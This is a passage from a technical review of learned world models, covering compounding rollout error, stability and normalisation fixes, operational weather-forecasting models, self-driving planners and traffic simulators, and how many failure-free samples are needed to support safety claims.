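Another advantage of the one-step model is that each training target contains only one random jolt. A target 20 steps ahead contains the effects of 20 jolts, which make the coefficients harder to estimate. The intermediate predictor has as many coefficients as the one-step model but comes second because it trains on these noisier targets. When the state is a single number and there are no actions, the one-step model's advantage disappears as the eigenvalue approaches 1. The simulations confirmed that the advantage can persist in larger systems if another eigenvalue stays below 1.

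This result is surprising because direct prediction is meant to prevent compounding error. The one-step model's errors feed into later predictions, but they are small because the model learns efficiently, and a stable system shrinks them. The theorem assumes that the true system is linear and that the model's inputs include everything that affects the next state.

### When part of the state is hidden

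The order reverses if the predictor's input includes only part of the state, such as position without speed, or comes from a noisy sensor. With unlimited data, the direct predictor then has the lowest error and the one-step rollout the highest. This is because the direct predictor can use the best linear formula for each horizon, while the intermediate predictor is limited to formulas that come from repeating one step. The one-step rollout uses just one of those formulas, selected for its accuracy after a single step.

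One of their examples is the two-number system from the discussion of worst-case bounds, in which both eigenvalues are 0.9 and the second number feeds into the first. The sensor measures only the first number, with noise. Because this number changes slowly, consecutive measurements are similar, and the one-step fit learns to multiply by 0.99. After 20 steps, the rollout still predicts 80% of the original measurement, while the best 20-step formula for this system predicts 37%. After 50 steps, the figures are 57% and 3%. The one-step model is almost right about the next measurement, but it represents the effect of the unmeasured second number as persistence in the first, and more data will not correct this.

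All three predictors use only the latest measurement. A one-step model that also uses earlier measurements could estimate the hidden number and might then regain its advantage. Somalwar and colleagues don't test this, so their result supports direct prediction over a one-step model without memory, but is weaker evidence about world models that build an internal state from past images. They also found the same two orderings in a small nonlinear system, averaged over 200 datasets of 300 steps each.

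### What holds in closed-loop control

Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors for model predictive control, planning H steps ahead. They prove that when the full state is visible, the one-step model's control cost approaches the ideal at least as fast as the intermediate predictor's, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with H. In a simulation with a 20-step horizon, the one-step model again did better than the intermediate one. But the direct predictor also beat the intermediate one despite predicting less accurately, so lower prediction error did not always mean better control.

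They tested whether each controller kept the system stable when part of the state was hidden. For one system, the controllers built on repeated one-step predictions succeeded, except that the ordinary one-step model failed when data were scarce. For the other, only the controller with the direct predictor succeeded. Both systems would have been stable without control, so the failed controllers caused the instability even though they took a fresh measurement at every step. The cloned policies of Simchowitz and colleagues also made a stable system unstable.

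Somalwar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the direct predictor's success. First, its predictions are closer to the truth, so the resulting actions are closer to those of a controller that keeps the system stable. Second, in a stable system, errors many steps ahead come mostly from the movements that fade most slowly, which are also the ones a controller must get right. Their examples are small systems, and they leave a general theory to future work.

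### Stability and energy constraints

An engineer who knows that the real system is stable can constrain the model to be stable too. In 2007 Sajid Siddiqi, Byron Boots and Geoffrey Gordon did this for linear models. They fitted the model, tested its stability, added a constraint that ruled out the unstable solution, and fitted it again, repeating these steps until the result was stable. This method requires some extra computation and slightly reduces one-step accuracy. In the slot-car experiment, it would have directly ruled out the eigenvalue of 1.0122.

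If the system is actually unstable, the constraint prevents the model from predicting the instability. Suppose the real state grows by 5% per step and the constraint limits the model to a factor of 0.99. Starting from 1, the real state reaches 11.5 after 50 steps, while the prediction falls to 0.6. In the standard bound, the model's L is now below 1, but its one-step error ε grows with the real state.

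Energy constraints suit systems that conserve energy, such as a frictionless pendulum. Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski proposed Hamiltonian neural networks in 2019. The network learns a formula for the system's energy, and the motion is calculated from that formula using the laws of mechanics, so it conserves the learned energy. If an ordinary model's predictions gained 1% in energy at each step, the predicted energy would be about 145 times the original after 500 steps.

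The constraint limits how far the pendulum swings in the model, but the timing can still be wrong. If the predicted swing is 1% too slow, then after 50 full swings the model has the weight on the wrong side. A robot that used the model to time its reach past the pendulum would still be hit. Real machines also have motors and friction, so the model needs extra terms for the energy that enters and leaves.

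### Layer normalisation

Neural networks allow a less specific constraint. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer at every step so that, taken together, they always have the same size. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use it in a world model that predicts the change in the state. If the last hidden layer has k numbers and ‖W‖ is the most that the output weights can stretch them, the predicted state can't move by more than √k·‖W‖ in a step. After H steps,

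distance moved in the rollout ≤ H·√k·‖W‖

The rollout can therefore drift in proportion to H, but not exponentially. With k = 200 and ‖W‖ = 1, the limit is 14 units per step, or 1,400 after 100 steps, which still allows large errors. The method adds almost no computation.

Ni and colleagues trained six sets of models on different recordings of simulated robots and tested each on three kinds of recorded behaviour, for a total of 18 setups. In each setup they ran 200 rollouts with the recorded actions, with and without normalisation. Without normalisation, the 95th percentile of the error exploded in 16 setups and the median in 12, so in four setups the error exploded in the worst rollouts but not in the typical one. With normalisation, neither measure exploded in any setup. Ten of the 200 rollouts lie above the 95th percentile, so it understates the worst-case error.

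The failures depended on both the training data and the test actions. Models trained on random behaviour coped with random actions, but their errors exploded when they were given the actions of more skilled policies. In the two setups without any explosions, the training data came from many stages of a policy's learning and the test actions were random. The training data probably included actions similar to those in the test.

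### Short rollouts and stopping rules

A rollout can also end before its errors become large. Michael Janner and colleagues did this in 2019 with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO picks states from anywhere in the real recordings, rolls the model out for a few steps from each, and trains the policy on a mixture of real and predicted steps. A task may last 1,000 steps, but the model never has to predict that far ahead, because the starting states cover the whole task.

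The policy still has to account for what happens after the rollout ends, so it relies on a value function, a learned estimate of all future reward. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's, the value estimate has a weight of 95% after a five-step rollout and 8% after 256 steps. Short rollouts therefore reduce the effect of model errors but increase the effect of value function errors. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes five seconds to stop. A one-second rollout can't show whether it will stop in time, so the policy has to rely on the value function to estimate that.

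Ni and colleagues found that this exchange can fail in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy trains only on recordings and cannot test its estimates. They use an ensemble of 100 networks and stop a rollout when the spread of the networks' mean predictions exceeds a limit, set at a chosen percentile of the spread on the recorded data. With the limit at the 90th percentile, rollouts lasted between about one and ten steps, and the policy scored close to zero on 16 of 28 datasets. The value function had overestimated the rewards, and no real experience corrected it. The policy failed on six datasets with the limit at the 99th percentile and on none at the 99.9th.

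The best results came from the loosest limit, which was set at the largest disagreement anywhere in the recordings. With that limit, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps on most of the 1,000-step tasks. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the average score on the standard walking and running tasks from 80 to 66.

These results support long rollouts only for training that omits the usual penalty for unfamiliar actions. The best rival methods, which generally keep such a penalty, still had higher average scores on all four groups of tasks. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real environment. This is common practice, but an engineer who trains offline because trials are dangerous could not do it.

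Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error. In five of the 18 setups, its rank correlation with the actual error was below 0.6. Ni and colleagues reply that a stopping rule only needs disagreement to exceed the limit when the error is severe. But networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake. If none of the recordings shows an icy road, 100 networks may all predict a normal braking distance on ice, and the rollout will continue with that error. A controller on a real machine also needs a safe action, such as slowing down, for when its prediction stops early.

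Replanning from fresh measurements removes accumulated prediction error, but it requires fast sensors and a fast planner. If planning takes a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres before it acts on the result.

### Choosing between the methods

Somalwar and colleagues compare three methods on equal terms. Most of the other results compare a method only with an untreated one-step model, so they don't show which method is best. Several of the methods can work together, as layer normalisation and ensemble stopping do in Ni and colleagues' work.

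Lower average error does not guarantee that any of these methods is safe. In four setups, only the worst rollouts exploded, so an engineer who checked the median would have found the results acceptable. Methods that pull predictions back towards recorded behaviour can reduce average error on recordings while hiding an instability that matters once a planner leaves the recorded path.

| Method | Cause it treats | Where it fails |
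|---|---|---|
| Data as Demonstrator | Training data contain no predicted states | The corrections conflict, or teach the model that an unstable system recovers |
| Scheduled sampling | Training data contain no predicted states | The future can branch, as at the amber light |
| Self forcing | Training data contain no self-generated video | Videos run longer than the training clips, or respond wrongly to actions |
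| Loss over several steps | One-step training ignores later errors | Gradients explode or vanish, and noise builds up in the targets |
| Noise on the inputs | The model overreacts to small input errors | The real system amplifies disturbances |
| Direct or chunk-wise prediction | The model feeds on its own output | Data are scarce, or the task goes beyond the trained horizon |
| Stability or energy constraint | The model amplifies errors more than the real system does | The real system is unstable, or gains and loses energy |
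| Layer normalisation | Predictions run away exponentially | The prediction is wrong but stays within the limit |
| Short rollouts from real states | Errors grow with the horizon | The danger lies beyond the rollout and the value estimate misses it |
| Stopping when an ensemble disagrees | The rollout enters unfamiliar states | All the networks share the same mistake |
| Replanning from measurements | Prediction error builds up between measurements | The action is irreversible, or a biased model makes the controller unstable |

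## What deployed systems show: weather forecasting and automated driving

Since 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run learned one-step models every day, and meteorologists have checked the forecasts against the weather that followed. ECMWF runs AIFS Single, which gives one forecast, and AIFS ENS, which gives an ensemble of 51 possible forecasts. Google has a competing ensemble model, WeatherNext 3, which it uses in Search, Gemini and Maps, according to its *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).

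### Ten days in 40 steps

The state in these models is a set of world maps of temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities, many of them at several heights. AIFS predicts six hours at a time out to 240 hours (ECMWF, 2026), so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of 40 steps. Only the first step starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present weather that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast.

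WeatherNext 3 makes a 15-day forecast in 60 steps, each of which takes in two six-hour windows and predicts the next one (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026). For rain and surface weather, the model predicts all six hourly values in a window at once, so none of them is an input to another. Some outputs, such as the temperature at weather stations, never return to the model as inputs, so errors in them can't compound.

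Every new forecast discards the prediction error built up in the previous one. Google starts a new forecast every hour. WeatherNext 3 uses both a weather analysis, which is at least five hours old by the time it is available, and satellite images, which are only about an hour old. Rasp and colleagues found that starting forecasts hourly instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time for rain.

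### Accuracy by lead time

Forecasters usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average distance from member to outcome − ½ · average distance between two members

A lower CRPS is better, and for a single forecast it is the size of the error. The table's AIFS figures come from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*, and its WeatherNext figures come from Rasp and colleagues. "Medium range" means several days to about two weeks ahead.

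| Comparison | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS against ECMWF's physics-based models | Medium range | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| The same, for rain and snow | Medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day |
| WeatherNext 3 against WeatherNext 2, upper air | 6 hours | Worse for some variables |
| The same | Medium range | About 5% better, worth about 6 hours |
| WeatherNext 3 against AIFS ENS v2, upper air | First week | About 10% better on average |
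| WeatherNext 3 against WeatherNext 2, temperature at weather stations | Short lead times | Up to 30% better |

The comparison with AIFS ENS v2 is Google's own and covers only six weeks in July and August 2026. It also scores each model against a slightly different analysis. Google cites live tests by another organisation, Brightband, that also rank WeatherNext 3 first.

These figures give a rough estimate of how fast errors grow. If reducing the error by 5% adds six hours of useful forecast, then the error grows by about 5% every six hours and doubles in about three and a half days. Halving the error would therefore add only about three and a half days of useful forecast, however good the model already was. Chaos theory predicts this kind of fixed gain, although the real growth rate depends on the variable and the lead time.

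### When the inputs change

Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that learned models lead ECMWF's physics-based model by about a third of a forecast day. They add that this lead tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain the learned models on recent analyses.

ECMWF had a more severe form of this problem in May 2026, when it upgraded its physics-based model. The upgrade improved the treatment of sea ice and of the exchange between ocean and atmosphere, but it also changed the analysis from which AIFS starts, which made the existing AIFS models perform worse. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to adapt AIFS using five months of data from early versions of the upgrade. When the last round of training used only these data, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new behaviour, depending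 on the learning rate. Mixing in older analyses worked better.

The new AIFS Single had errors up to 30% larger than its predecessor's for temperatures near the ground in the Arctic. Chantry and colleagues scored each version against the analysis it started from, so part of the difference may come from the change in analysis. The degradation was less evident against direct observations. A robot could have the same trouble after an upgrade to its camera or position estimate, because its model learned from the old inputs, even though the new ones might be more accurate.

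### Blurred forecasts and how training can prevent them

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town and bring 10 mm of rain or to miss it and bring none. Forecasting 5 mm gives a squared error of 25 in both cases. Picking one of the two outcomes at random gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. Training on squared error therefore favours a forecast of 5 mm, even though neither outcome brings that amount.

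Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that this is why the early learned models produced maps that were too smooth. Smoothing also makes the members of an ensemble too similar, so the forecast probabilities no longer match how often events occur.

CRPS instead rewards the model for producing the real possibilities in the right proportions. If every member predicts 5 mm, each is 5 mm from the outcome and there is no distance between members to subtract, so the score is 5. If each member is a random draw of 0 or 10 mm, the average distance from the outcome is still 5, but the average distance between two members is also 5. Subtracting half of that gives a better score of 2.5.

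ECMWF and Google both train their ensemble models on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), using two members at a time and random noise inside the network to make them differ. Diffusion models can also produce sharp forecasts, but they call the network many times for every step of the rollout. A model trained on CRPS needs only one call per step, which also makes it practical to train over several steps.

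A sharper forecast can score worse on average error. The new version of AIFS Single smooths its forecasts less than the old one and has a slightly higher root-mean-square error in some comparisons, but Chantry and colleagues consider it more useful. ECMWF found that the new version also represents rising and sinking air more realistically, though this did not directly improve its scores.

CRPS training scores WeatherNext 3 separately at each place and time, so it does little to make the values within one ensemble member fit together. Rasp and colleagues show individual members with hexagonal patterns in the rain that follow the model's internal grid. At weather stations, one member may be too warm worldwide for six hours and then jump, because the model draws new noise at each step. The median and other statistics of the full ensemble are largely free of these faults.

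Rasp and colleagues reduced the bias of individual ensemble members for rain and cloud by also scoring the global average during training. Someone who needs the probability of frost can ignore faults in individual members, but a controller that plans against individual sampled trajectories would react to jumps that exist only in the model.

### Drift in longer runs

Rasp and colleagues also saw a clear case of compounding error. As a rollout went on, some points on the map took increasingly unrealistic values because variables with natural limits, such as cloud cover, had drifted outside the range of the training data. The team stopped this by forcing cloud cover back between 0 and 100%, and setting negative humidity, sunlight and rain to zero, at every step before feeding the output back into the model.

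ECMWF has also imposed physical limits on AIFS, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports much better rain forecasts as a result. But such limits can only catch impossible values, and Lang and Magnusson list several faults in the first version of AIFS ENS that stay within them. For example, after day seven its forecasts were sometimes far too cold at high altitude and around the Red Sea. It also predicted traces of rain in deserts, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours. That amount is negligible in one step, but over 40 steps it could total as much as 4 mm in a place that stays dry.

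Runs of months or years are harder still, and some learned models become unstable much sooner. In 2023, Ashesh Chattopadhyay and Pedram Hassanzadeh traced this instability to networks learning large weather patterns well but small ones poorly. Errors in the small patterns grow during the rollout and eventually spoil the large ones. Better architectures can help. The same year, Boris Bonev and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that a model built to respect the geometry of a sphere stayed physically plausible for a simulated year of 1,460 steps. Such a run shows that the model can keep producing plausible weather, which is a much weaker result than predicting the weather on a given day.

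For forecasts of up to two weeks, developers have mainly tried to make the model better at predicting from its own output or to reduce the number of steps. Google trains WeatherNext 3 first on single steps, then on rollouts that lengthen from two steps to eight. Eight steps cover 48 hours, so a 15-day forecast is still 7.5 times as long as the longest training rollout.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather (2023) uses four models, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to reach any lead time in as few calls as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven calls. But the weather may appear to jump between neighbouring hours, because their forecasts can come from very different chains of calls. For example, the forecast for hour 24 takes one call, while hour 23 takes six (three of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1). FuXi, a model from Fudan University, uses a six-hour step throughout, but has separate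 networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15 so that each can adapt to the inputs it will receive.

### Growth of tiny errors

Tiny disturbances in the real atmosphere grow quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone could forecast, even with almost perfect measurements. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces this butterfly effect by running the model from pairs of almost identical starting states and measuring how fast the forecasts diverged.

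When the starting difference between the model's forecasts was about as large as the uncertainty in today's analyses, the forecasts separated at roughly the rate seen in physics-based models. When the difference was much smaller, the fast initial growth didn't appear at all. If the model were right about this, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

The model still had good forecast scores because the training data and the tests contained errors of ordinary size. But a very small difference between two of its rollouts is not evidence that the real system's trajectories would also stay close together. If an engineer slightly changes the starting state of a learned model and sees no effect, the real machine may be stable, or the model may only be suppressing small disturbances.

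Ensembles have a related problem when the spread of their members doesn't match the actual error. AIFS ENS began with too much spread for many upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson think this was probably because it started from disturbances that ECMWF had sized for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. WeatherNext 3 has too little spread for the strength and size of tropical cyclones, perhaps because the larger network overfits the cyclone data.

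Overfitting reduces the spread because a model's spread is fitted to its training errors, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. To offset this, Google randomly switches off parts of the network. In training, the two members share the same reduced network, so the model can't learn to use the switching as a source of spread. In use, each member gets a different reduced network at each step, which adds to the spread the model learned in training.

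### From forecasts to control

Weather models show that a learned rollout can stay useful for dozens of steps in a chaotic system. However, their error grows by only about 5% per step, or about 20-fold over 60 steps. A small tilt in a weight balanced on top of a one-metre pole grows much faster, doubling about every 0.2 seconds if nothing corrects it. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the tilt grows by 17% per step, or about 12,000-fold over 60 steps. An engineer can therefore learn little about another machine from the number of steps over which a weather model stays useful.

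Forecasts also can't change the weather, so weather forecasting avoids both model exploitation and policy error. Forecasters don't choose the weather by searching for the best predicted outcome, and an inaccurate forecast doesn't push the real weather into more unusual conditions.

The weather scores are also mostly averages. Rasp and colleagues test rain forecasts only up to a threshold of 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain is too rare for a reliable score. Results for some rare events differ from the averages. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model but generally makes larger errors in their strength, because it makes them too weak. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, reports that AIFS also underestimated the peak wind of Storm Éowyn. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain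 in a day to the southern Alps. Both of ECMWF's ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event, but both underestimated the peak, and AIFS ENS did so by more, probably partly because its grid is coarser.

Forecasters can allow for a known weakness like this before they issue a warning, and Google tells its users to follow official alerts when life or property is at risk. When a self-driving car underestimates the closing speed of a lorry, nobody reviews the estimate before the car acts on it.

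### Matching human driving and driving well

Planners for self-driving cars make it easy to measure the difference between prediction and control. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues compared several planners on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recordings of human driving in four cities. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's path over the next eight seconds matches what the human driver did. The planner always starts from a recorded state. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds while other cars respond to it. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

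| Planner | Match with the human driver | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000 | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which combines the two PDM planners | 84 | 92 |

Among the single-method planners, the network that best matched the human driver drove worse than a formula more than 20 years old. The network's only inputs are the car's recent motion and the centre line of its lane, so it has no information about other vehicles. It can still predict where a human driver will probably be in a few seconds, because cars mostly keep moving as they were, but driving requires more information.

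A path can match the human driver's poorly and still be safe. If two drivers approach a red light at 15 metres per second and one starts braking a second earlier, both stop safely, 15 metres apart. But a path only 30 cm from the human's may hit a parked car. Even the human's own path scores only 80 in simulation, because the other cars don't behave exactly as they did on the day and a replayed path can't respond to them.

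PDM-Closed uses rollouts to choose among 15 combinations of target speed and sideways position. It simulates each for four seconds and takes the one with the best result. It assumes that all other road users keep their present speed and direction. This is a poor forecast over four seconds, but the planner makes a new one ten times a second. In these scenarios, frequent correction and an explicit check for collisions evidently mattered more than accurately predicting what a human would do.

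PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of that plan and uses a learned network to adjust the rest. The car replans long before it reaches the adjusted part, so it drives just as it does with PDM-Closed. The adjustment therefore doubles the score for matching the human driver, from 42 to 84, without making the car any safer.

The comparison could favour the planner that uses the Intelligent Driver Model, because the other simulated cars follow the same model, but that planner scored almost the same when the other cars replayed their recordings. Learned planners have also improved since 2023, so the results are better evidence about the two scores than about the best design for a planner. An average of 92 does not show how the failures are distributed. A scenario scores zero if the planner is at fault in a collision with another vehicle, so the same average could come from small flaws in every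 scenario or from a crash in 8% of them.

### Traffic simulators that generate one token at a time

The result of a closed-loop test depends on the simulated traffic. Many recent simulators generate traffic much as a language model generates text. In *Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation*, Zhao, Ban and colleagues (2025) divide the possible combinations of acceleration and turning rate into a fixed set of tokens. For each road user, the model predicts the probability of every token from the map and the movements of everyone nearby. A formula from mechanics then converts the chosen token into the next position and speed, and the process repeats.

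Because the formula supplies the physics, a simulated car can't slide sideways or stop instantly. Small errors in the choice of token can still accumulate. Suppose the tokens for acceleration are 0.5 metres per second squared apart, so the nearest token can be off by up to 0.25. If the error is always 0.25 in the same direction, the car is 8 metres out of place after eight seconds.

Developers often want to tell a simulated car to change lanes, for example. Earlier systems attached one such instruction to a period of several seconds. Zhao and colleagues point out that the period may include the end of the lane change and the start of ordinary driving, so the model learns to associate "change lanes" with driving straight ahead. Their model instead predicts a new instruction for every frame and then a movement that fits it. This keeps instructions and movements aligned, but later predictions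 now depend on the model's earlier instructions as well as its earlier movements. If it wrongly predicts that a lane change is over, the movements that follow will be based on that mistake.

These simulators usually train on true histories, so their inputs contain their own errors only in use. In 2025, Zhejun Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a solution called CAT-K ("closest among top-K"). During a further round of training, the model runs a rollout from a recorded scene. At each step, it takes whichever of its K most likely tokens leads closest to the recorded next position. The training target is then the token that would best return the car to the recorded trajectory from its current position.

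The main objection to scheduled sampling is that it can pair one choice at the amber light, such as braking, with the outcome of the other, accelerating. CAT-K avoids this because both choices are among the likely tokens, and it picks the one the driver made. The rollout then differs from the recording only by small errors, and the recording is a sensible guide for correcting them.

Learned corrections are also more realistic in simulated drivers than in a model of physics. Data as Demonstrator can teach a physics model that a tilted pole rights itself, which is false, but a real driver who is half a metre off centre can steer back. The simulated drivers may still become too good at recovering, and unusually careful traffic would make the planner under test look safer than it is.

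After this training, a model with 7 million parameters outperformed a 102-million-parameter model of the same family and ranked first on the leaderboard of Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge at the time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, asks entrants to generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds of each recorded scene. It compares these versions with the recording on statistics such as speeds, distances between vehicles and collisions, and combines the results into one realism score with a maximum of 1.

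Two traffic simulators from 2025, TrajTok and SMART-R1, reported scores of 0.7852 and 0.7858. SMART-R1 added reinforcement learning on its own rollouts. The score averages over many ordinary scenes, so a gap of 0.0006 doesn't indicate which simulator produces realistic near-misses. The recordings also contain few examples of how people respond to a car that behaves strangely, so the simulated traffic is least reliable when the planner makes an unusual mistake.

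### Checks before the car moves

Operators say they don't rely on the generated path alone. Waymo has described a model that produces trajectories for the car together with signals for validating them. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, describes a system in which learned components propose and rank actions, while fixed rules that it calls invariants restrict what the lorry may do. An outsider can't tell from these descriptions how often a check lets through a dangerous trajectory or rejects a safe one.

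A check on the planner is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a learned model predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, and the planner chooses a path that passes close by. A check that uses the same prediction will approve the path. A separate check could assume that the pedestrian may step out at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, and reject any path that leaves too little room to stop. It would catch this error, but also slow the car for many people who were never going to cross. On a busy street the car might barely move, so engineers have to decide which human movements are unlikely enough to ignore.

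## What sampled futures can prove about safety

A learned model can estimate how unlikely a movement is. Suppose a planner runs such a model 1,000 times as a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, drawing each next state at random, and the car hits nobody in any of the rollouts. This shows only that collisions are rare in the model's predictions, so it is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

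### Sampling error and model error

Let p be the real chance that a plan ends in a collision, q the chance according to the model, and q̂ the share of sampled rollouts that end in one. Then

|q̂ − p| ≤ |q̂ − q| + |q − p|

The gap between q̂ and q is the Monte Carlo error, which comes from sampling a limited number of rollouts, N, and shrinks as N grows. The gap between q and p is the model error, which does not depend on N. In the extreme case of Lobel and Parr's machine, whose model gives failure zero probability, the Monte Carlo error is zero but the estimate for a 50-step run is wrong by 40 percentage points.

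The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. A car that does this usually hits nobody, so counting simulated collisions would miss the fault.

### Three divided by N

If the rollouts are independent and each has probability q of containing a failure, the chance that none of N rollouts contains one is (1 − q)^N. This chance is below 5% when q is above about 3/N. After N rollouts without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is at most about 3/N. For 1,000 rollouts the limit is 0.3%, and a limit of 10⁻⁸ requires 300 million rollouts without a failure. If one of the N rollouts contains a failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/N.

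The same rule applies to real journeys, which have no model error. Three hundred million ten-second stretches of driving take about 830,000 hours, or 35 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving continuously. But a software update changes the system, so strictly the count should restart after each one.

The rule also holds only if the engineer chose the plan before drawing the rollouts. Suppose a planner compares 500 plans, each of which fails in 0.5% of the model's futures, and tests each with 1,000 separate rollouts. Each plan has a 0.7% chance of showing no failures, so about three of the 500 will look perfect by luck. The planner then picks one of these and reports that its failure probability is at most 0.3%, which is wrong even within the model. To be 95% confident about all 500 plans, it would need about 9.2/δ rollouts per plan instead of 3/δ, where δ is the failure probability it wants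 to rule out. This corrects only for luck in the draws, not for model exploitation.

### How rare failures have to be

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found no δ below 0.001 in the methods they reviewed for planning safely around people. If δ is 0.001 for each ten-second plan, we would expect a violation every 10,000 seconds, or about three hours. Some violations would be harmless, because a car can leave the region a planner predicted for it without hitting anything. Even so, Cheng and colleagues estimate from US traffic data that the equivalent figure for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷ per plan, and they argue that robots need 10⁻⁸ or less.

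Official figures use other units, such as failures or deaths per hour. For large aircraft, US and European guidance requires catastrophic failures to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target below 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous random hardware failures at its strictest level. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated driving gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may justify a different measure.

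| Figure | Per ten-second plan | Failure-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ that Cheng and colleagues found in use | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Limit that Cheng and colleagues propose | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| EU, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 billion |
| ISO 26262, 10⁻⁸ hardware failures per hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 billion |
| Aircraft, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 trillion |

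The conversions show only the scale of the problem, since a death, a hardware fault and a car leaving its predicted region are different events. The hardware figure also excludes software errors, which are part of the design and don't occur at random like a broken wire. To control these errors, ISO 26262 and the aviation guidance set requirements for how developers specify, write and test software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended this approach to machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, which covers models that stop learning before approval, the agency asks for evidence about the data, the training and how well the model performs on new inputs.

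### Rare behaviour on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues tested whether learned models get such small probabilities right. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, and extracted ten-second trajectories and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. Each model used the first two seconds to predict a region meant to contain the rest of the trajectory with probability 1 − δ.

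The test was much easier than prediction on the road would be. Every test trajectory had close matches in the training data, with similar traffic around the car and a path within two feet over the first two seconds. The models also received the lane the car would end up in as input. Because planners replan, a prediction counted as wrong only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds.

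A bell curve predicted roughly the right number of violations when δ was 1% or more, but was highly inaccurate below that. The learned models' probabilities for rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two to four bell curves did no better at low δ. The regions also became too large to be useful. At five standard deviations, or a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the region for one car spread into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive beside it.

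Quantile regression estimates the smallest region that contains a share 1 − δ of the recorded trajectories, without assuming a shape for their distribution. It did much better than the bell curve for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because so few recorded trajectories lie outside the region that its edge is hard to locate. Even with a million artificial training points and test points from the same distribution, it was accurate only down to a δ of about 0.001.

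The smallest δ at which quantile regression was accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continued, reaching a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, but learning theory supports the trend. The number of examples needed to learn a region with an error of at most δ grows at least in proportion to 1/δ times a measure of the model's flexibility. Learning a region therefore takes much more data than checking a finished one, for which 3/δ examples are enough.

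Newer networks predict motion better than those of 2021, but if a network outputs a bell curve, the probabilities it gives to rare motions still depend on the shape of that curve's tails. Adding a second predictor may not help much either. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together only once in 100 million, but Cheng and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption only for sensors, not for predictions of human behaviour. When a driver does something unexpected, both predictors are likely to be wrong at once.

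One proposal is to add rules that people can be relied on to follow, for example that a driver who appears to yield to a merging car will not then speed up and hit it. This would exclude many of the worst trajectories without estimating their probability. But the guarantee would then depend on drivers following the rules, and some don't.

### Small errors in the tails

A model can fit ordinary behaviour well and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose a driver's random sideways movements have a standard deviation of 1 unit in 99% of steps and 5 units in the other 1%, when he is distracted. A bell curve with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 1.11, which looks like a good fit. The real chance of a movement of more than 6 units to the left is about 0.12% per step, but under the bell curve it is about 4 in 100 million.

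Over a 30-step plan, the driver has a 3.4% chance of making at least one such movement, but under the model the chance is about one in a million. A thousand rollouts would almost certainly show none, and drawing more would only estimate the model's wrong figure more precisely.

The error multiplies if an accident requires several unusual steps in a row. If each step has a real chance of 1 in 1,000 and the model assigns it 1 in 2,000, then three in a row are eight times as likely as the model predicts.

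### Redrawing what should stay fixed

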